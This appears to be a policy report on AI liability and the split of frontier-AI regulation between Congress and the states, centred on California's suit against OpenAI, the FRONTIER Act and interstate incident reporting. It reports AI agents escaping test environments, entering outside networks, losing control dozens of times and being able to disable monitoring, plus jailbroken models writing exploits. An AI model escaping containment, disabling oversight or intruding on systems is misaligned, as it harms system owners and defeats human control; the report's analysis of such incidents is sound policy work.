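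California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test areas. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

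California wants court-ordered changes, the return of any money OpenAI gained improperly, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) described the payments as damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. It would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counts once against each of the two named defendants, but could be far larger if each misleading statement counts separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications as violations.

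The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, but much of that harm hasn't happened. Courts also disagree about how far to extend nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it would not apply nuisance law to a lawful product, while California's courts have accepted a nuisance claim over lead paint.

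OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on either of California's claims when the case was reported in November.

Other states have sought answers about the breach without suing, including through a coalition of 15 states announced in Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California could also enforce an existing agreement with OpenAI. When Bonta cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney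 general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Enforcing those specific written commitments may be easier than persuading a court to extend nuisance law.

### A criminal uses a model to breach a county

Suppose a criminal tricks a public AI model into writing an exploit, enters a county's payroll system through an unpatched server and copies 20,000 employees' records. If the police find him, the criminal case is simple because he knew what he was doing. The employees may struggle to recover anything from the county because it has legal immunity. If a contractor ran the server and left a critical patch uninstalled for two months, the attorney general has a good case against the contractor.

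The developer would be the hardest to hold liable. The county would need to obtain the criminal's account records, show that the model's help was decisive, and identify a safeguard that the developer should have had. A plaintiff could use OpenAI's published jailbreak tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did not refuse every forbidden request, to show that the company expected some attacks to get through. But the same tests would help OpenAI against a deception claim, because it never promised perfect safeguards. The county's case would be much stronger if the developer had flagged the account weeks earlier and done nothing.

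### A developer's agent enters a state system

Suppose an agent escapes from a test, spends six hours inside a state licensing database and copies nothing. No criminal is involved, so it is much easier to prove that the developer caused the break-in than when a criminal misuses a model. The developer is also unlikely to succeed by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own false statements. Since the Hugging Face attack, developers also can't plausibly say that nobody expected agents to escape.

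A prosecutor would still need a defendant who knew of the break-in, and the state may have suffered little measurable harm. California's computer-crime act lets an owner sue for the cost of checking whether an intruder altered the system, but that claim also requires a knowing violation. If the check took 400 staff hours at $75 an hour, the loss would be $30,000, probably less than the cost of a contested lawsuit.

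The attorney general would therefore do better to bring an unfair-practices claim, or use the threat of one to negotiate. A useful settlement would require the developer to pay for the investigation, hand over its logs, isolate future tests and notify the state of later break-ins. The state should ask the developer in writing, within days, to preserve its records, because the agent's messages may be the best evidence of what happened.

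### What liability can change

Liability makes companies pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. It can also cover cases that the frontier AI statutes miss, since a negligence claim does not require $1 billion in damage or a model trained with a particular amount of computing power. A court can find that a company was careless even if the legislature did not predict the kind of attack involved.

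But lawsuits are slow. Santa Clara County sued the lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. California took only four months to sue OpenAI, but a contested case could last for years, and any final order might come after OpenAI had retired the models involved. A judge can issue an early injunction, but only if the state persuades the judge that it is likely to win. None of this will deter a foreign developer with no American assets.

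Security specialists worry, with good reason, that lawsuits will discourage disclosure. NPR reported that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta also cites the company's October report that internal agents could disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI points to its publications as proof of its openness. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude it is safer to publish less. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks and found that lawyers often discouraged written reports on breaches for fear that plaintiffs would obtain them.

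Yet California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Reducing the penalties for developers that report break-ins promptly would be better than granting them complete immunity for anything they disclose, which would let them escape responsibility by confessing. California's evidence law already does something similar in negligence cases by barring plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was at fault.

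## Proposals for dividing the work between Washington and the states

Congress could decide which AI rules belong to the states but has not yet passed a law doing so. The proposals before it differ mainly in how much state law they would override and what federal duties, if any, would replace it.

The broadest proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into a 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so the vote does not show that senators would reject a narrower bill that included such rules.

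### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also recommended that states should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalise developers when other people use their models to break the law, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

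The limit on penalising developers could stop a state from acting against a company that kept serving a customer it had flagged for hacking, but it would not obviously protect a company whose own agents broke into someone's network. The framework also recommends relying on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. The association's summary mentions better technical capacity for national security agencies, but no duty for developers to publish safety policies or report incidents.

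### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states more in return for limits on their laws. For three years, their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left state laws on the use of AI in force. Large frontier developers would have had to write risk plans before releasing new models and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

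According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three, though some press coverage said they would survive. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

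The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier safety as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

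The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. It would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duties would begin later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would not need to publish safety policies until March 2028. States might be unable to enforce their own rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

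In some ways the federal duties are stronger than the state ones. The state definitions of catastrophic risk leave out most cyberattacks that a person directs, while the federal definition includes a model that helps someone develop or release a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. But the federal bill does not define a cyber weapon, and it keeps the states' high thresholds for casualties and damage.

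Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company complied with the law and its own policy.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The bill gives states no formal role in these decisions.

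### Which state tools would survive

| State tool | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer duties | Bars most safety-policy, audit and registration rules | Keeps rules that protect more than the federal ones |
| Incident reports | Bars duties to report to states; attorneys general can ask for the federal reports | Keeps stronger state duties |
| Contract terms | Keeps them for state governments; less clear for cities and counties | Probably keeps them |
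| Utility rules | Keeps them | Probably keeps them |
| General liability | Keeps it, except for most claims against licensed verifiers | Probably keeps it |

The outline in the last column is a summary of changes that Trahan released on 19 November. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, so its effect on contracts, utilities and liability is inferred from the July bill.

**Developer duties.** The sponsors aimed Section 9 at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations. The sponsors' stated aim weighs against that argument, as does Section 9's ban on enforcing such rules as well as adopting them.

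Some duties fall outside the three areas. A state rule requiring developers to isolate their test environments governs how they work, and requires no disclosure, audit or report. SB 53's ban on punishing whistleblowers governs how a company treats its employees. Both might survive, though a developer could argue that they conflict with the federal scheme in other ways. The June draft would probably have barred the rule on test environments, because that rule regulates development directly.

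**Incident reports.** Under the bill, California's emergency services office would probably lose its right to reports from developers. Developers would instead report to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The bill sets no deadline for forwarding them and does not say whether an attorney general may share them with the state's cyber centre, which would have to warn hospitals and counties.

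However, the federal reports would cover more events. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model would count even if it harmed nobody. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the bill had been in force and the agents' escape had counted as loss of control, the company would have had to report it by 23 July.

A state attorney general who opted in could also sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state would have to wait to pursue its case.

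If federal law preempted a state's reporting statute, the state could still ask for similar reports in its contracts. The July bill protects rules on how "State governments" buy or use AI but doesn't mention local governments, so it may not protect a county's contract terms. A county could argue that a contract is a voluntary agreement, not a legal requirement of the kind the bill bars, but Congress could settle the matter by adding "and local".

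A patching deadline for water or power companies applies whether or not they use AI, so it easily qualifies as a general law. States could also restrict how utilities use AI agents. The risk of federal preemption increases if a state lets utilities buy only models whose developers have passed a state audit, because that would indirectly regulate the developers.

**General liability.** Negligence, consumer protection and computer-crime laws would remain in force because they do not single out AI developers. California could continue its unfair competition suit against OpenAI. A new law on damages caused by AI agents might also be allowed, since liability is not one of the three barred areas.

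The main exception is that a county could not sue a licensed verifier for the cost of rebuilding its systems, even if the verifier had carelessly approved a model that then caused a catastrophe. People could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and only in federal court.

### Floor preemption and the new Congress

Trahan's November outline would turn Section 9 into floor preemption, in which a federal minimum overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

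Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Deadlines are easy to compare. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, so the federal deadline would override it.

Audits are harder to compare because the Illinois law and the July bill cover different companies, and neither is stronger for all of them. Illinois's audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill's compliance audit applies to those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $700 million in AI spending over three years would face only the Illinois audit, while one with $100 million in revenue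 and $2 billion in AI spending would face only the federal audit.

The final text could require courts to compare individual provisions instead of whole laws. Federal medical privacy rules work this way, and define when a state provision is "more stringent". Comparing provisions would let Illinois keep its audit requirement even if its reporting rules were weaker than the federal ones. It would also leave companies with a mix of federal and state requirements.

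The November elections improved the prospects for floor preemption in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

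President Trump can still veto a new law, and his administration has called for a much wider ban on state rules. If every Democrat voted in favor, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

States may pass more frontier safety laws before Congress agrees on a standard. Only states with Democratic governors have passed such laws so far, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments.

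### The case for each division of labour

**One national rulebook.** Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he told a panel on 1 December that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". By CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Floor preemption would set minimum federal rules but let any state add stricter ones, so companies would still not have a single rulebook.

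The association estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions about productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the three frontier laws.

**Keeping the strongest state laws.** The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the best protections that states have already adopted. Its director, Alan Butler, argued in a panel discussion that courts could then use ordinary preemption to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. States could keep experimenting, and a weak compromise in Congress would not override the protections they already have.

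The objection to a federal floor is that the strictest large state would often set policy for the whole country, including people who did not elect its legislators, since a developer may prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere. This is tolerable for published safety policies and incident reports, because following the strictest rule mostly means more paperwork. It would be harder to accept if one state required developers to get its approval before releasing a model. The July bill would bar such a requirement, but a federal floor might leave it in force unless it violated the Constitution.

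On 22 November the National Governors Association published principles that would make the federal government responsible for national and international risks from AI development. States would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, according to *Governors want federal AI rules that leave states room to protect residents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, helped lead the work.

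Having Washington regulate the development of AI models and states regulate their use fits what each level of government does best. CAISI can test a model once for the whole country, while state officials know which hospitals and water systems need help. But incidents during development can harm outside organizations, as the Hugging Face attack did, and the next victim could be a state agency. The division also works only if Washington regulates development, and federal testing is still voluntary. States would therefore need a right to incident reports even if they left development to Washington.

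**Freedom to respond quickly.** Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who withdrew his frontier safety bill this year, plans to reintroduce it next session. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposes a three-year bar on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel. Keith attributes the three-year limit to the "Frontier AI Act", but it comes from the June draft.

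The rapid gains in the UK's cyber tests support Fiefia's point about the pace of change. Supporters of the June draft could answer that states would have kept their laws on the use of AI, and that an expiry date would force Congress to revisit the question. But neither provision would help with a new danger that arises inside a developer's own laboratory. The FRONTIER Act is worse in this respect because its bar never expires, though it leaves states free to act on more subjects.

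### What states could do together without Congress

The governors' principles are also meant to "promote consistency across state frameworks", according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). States do not need permission from Congress to pass matching laws or share staff. The Constitution requires Congress's consent for some agreements between states, but in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) the Supreme Court allowed a joint tax body without it. Each state could leave that body and reject its rules, and states should be able to do the same with a joint AI body.

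Other states could copy the definitions that California, New York and Illinois share, and every state could add the FRONTIER Act's wording on cyber weapons. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states, could write a common text. Legislatures often amend such texts, so governors should ask them to leave the definitions unchanged and put local additions in separate sections.

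States could share a team of evaluators and auditors. Ten specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year. If 20 states split that equally, each would pay $150,000, half the cost of one specialist. The team could test models that states want to buy and explain federal findings to state officials. It would lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that CAISI gets through its agreements with developers.

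States could also accept one another's audits, so that developers would not have to pay several auditors to check the same policy. Insurance regulators already do something similar when one state leads the examination of a company and others rely on its work. Schruers argues that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggests using international standards. Shared criteria, perhaps based on the ones California must write, would partly address that concern.

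**One incident form.** California, New York and Illinois could accept the same form, and a developer that filed it within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in all three. The form could ask for:

- the model involved, and when the developer discovered the incident;
- any outside systems the model entered, and whether their owners know;
- whether the incident is continuing;
- a technical contact who can answer questions at any hour;
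- permission to share the report with other states' cyber centres.

The request for permission matters because California's law does not list other states among those who may receive a report. A developer could refuse, but officials would then know to ask why. The form would not widen the legal definition of an incident, so states would also need to invite voluntary reports of events outside that definition, such as the Hugging Face attack.

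States could choose a small group of security officials to speak regularly with CAISI and CISA. CISA is easier to work with, since a law enacted in January 2021 requires it to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator for each state. CAISI works mainly with developers and may have promised them confidentiality. But it could still tell states that a more capable model is likely within weeks, without naming it, so that they could patch exposed systems first.

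States cannot make either agency take part, and CISA is short of staff. But states can offer something useful in return, such as early reports of attacks on counties and utilities. States and the agencies should agree in writing on the contacts for each side and what they may share, so that the arrangement survives a change of officials.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states probably could not require an incident form or audits of developers' safety policies. States could still test the models they buy and talk to CAISI and CISA. They could also agree on how attorneys general should pass warnings from the federal reports to state cyber centres, if the Commerce Department's rules allow it.
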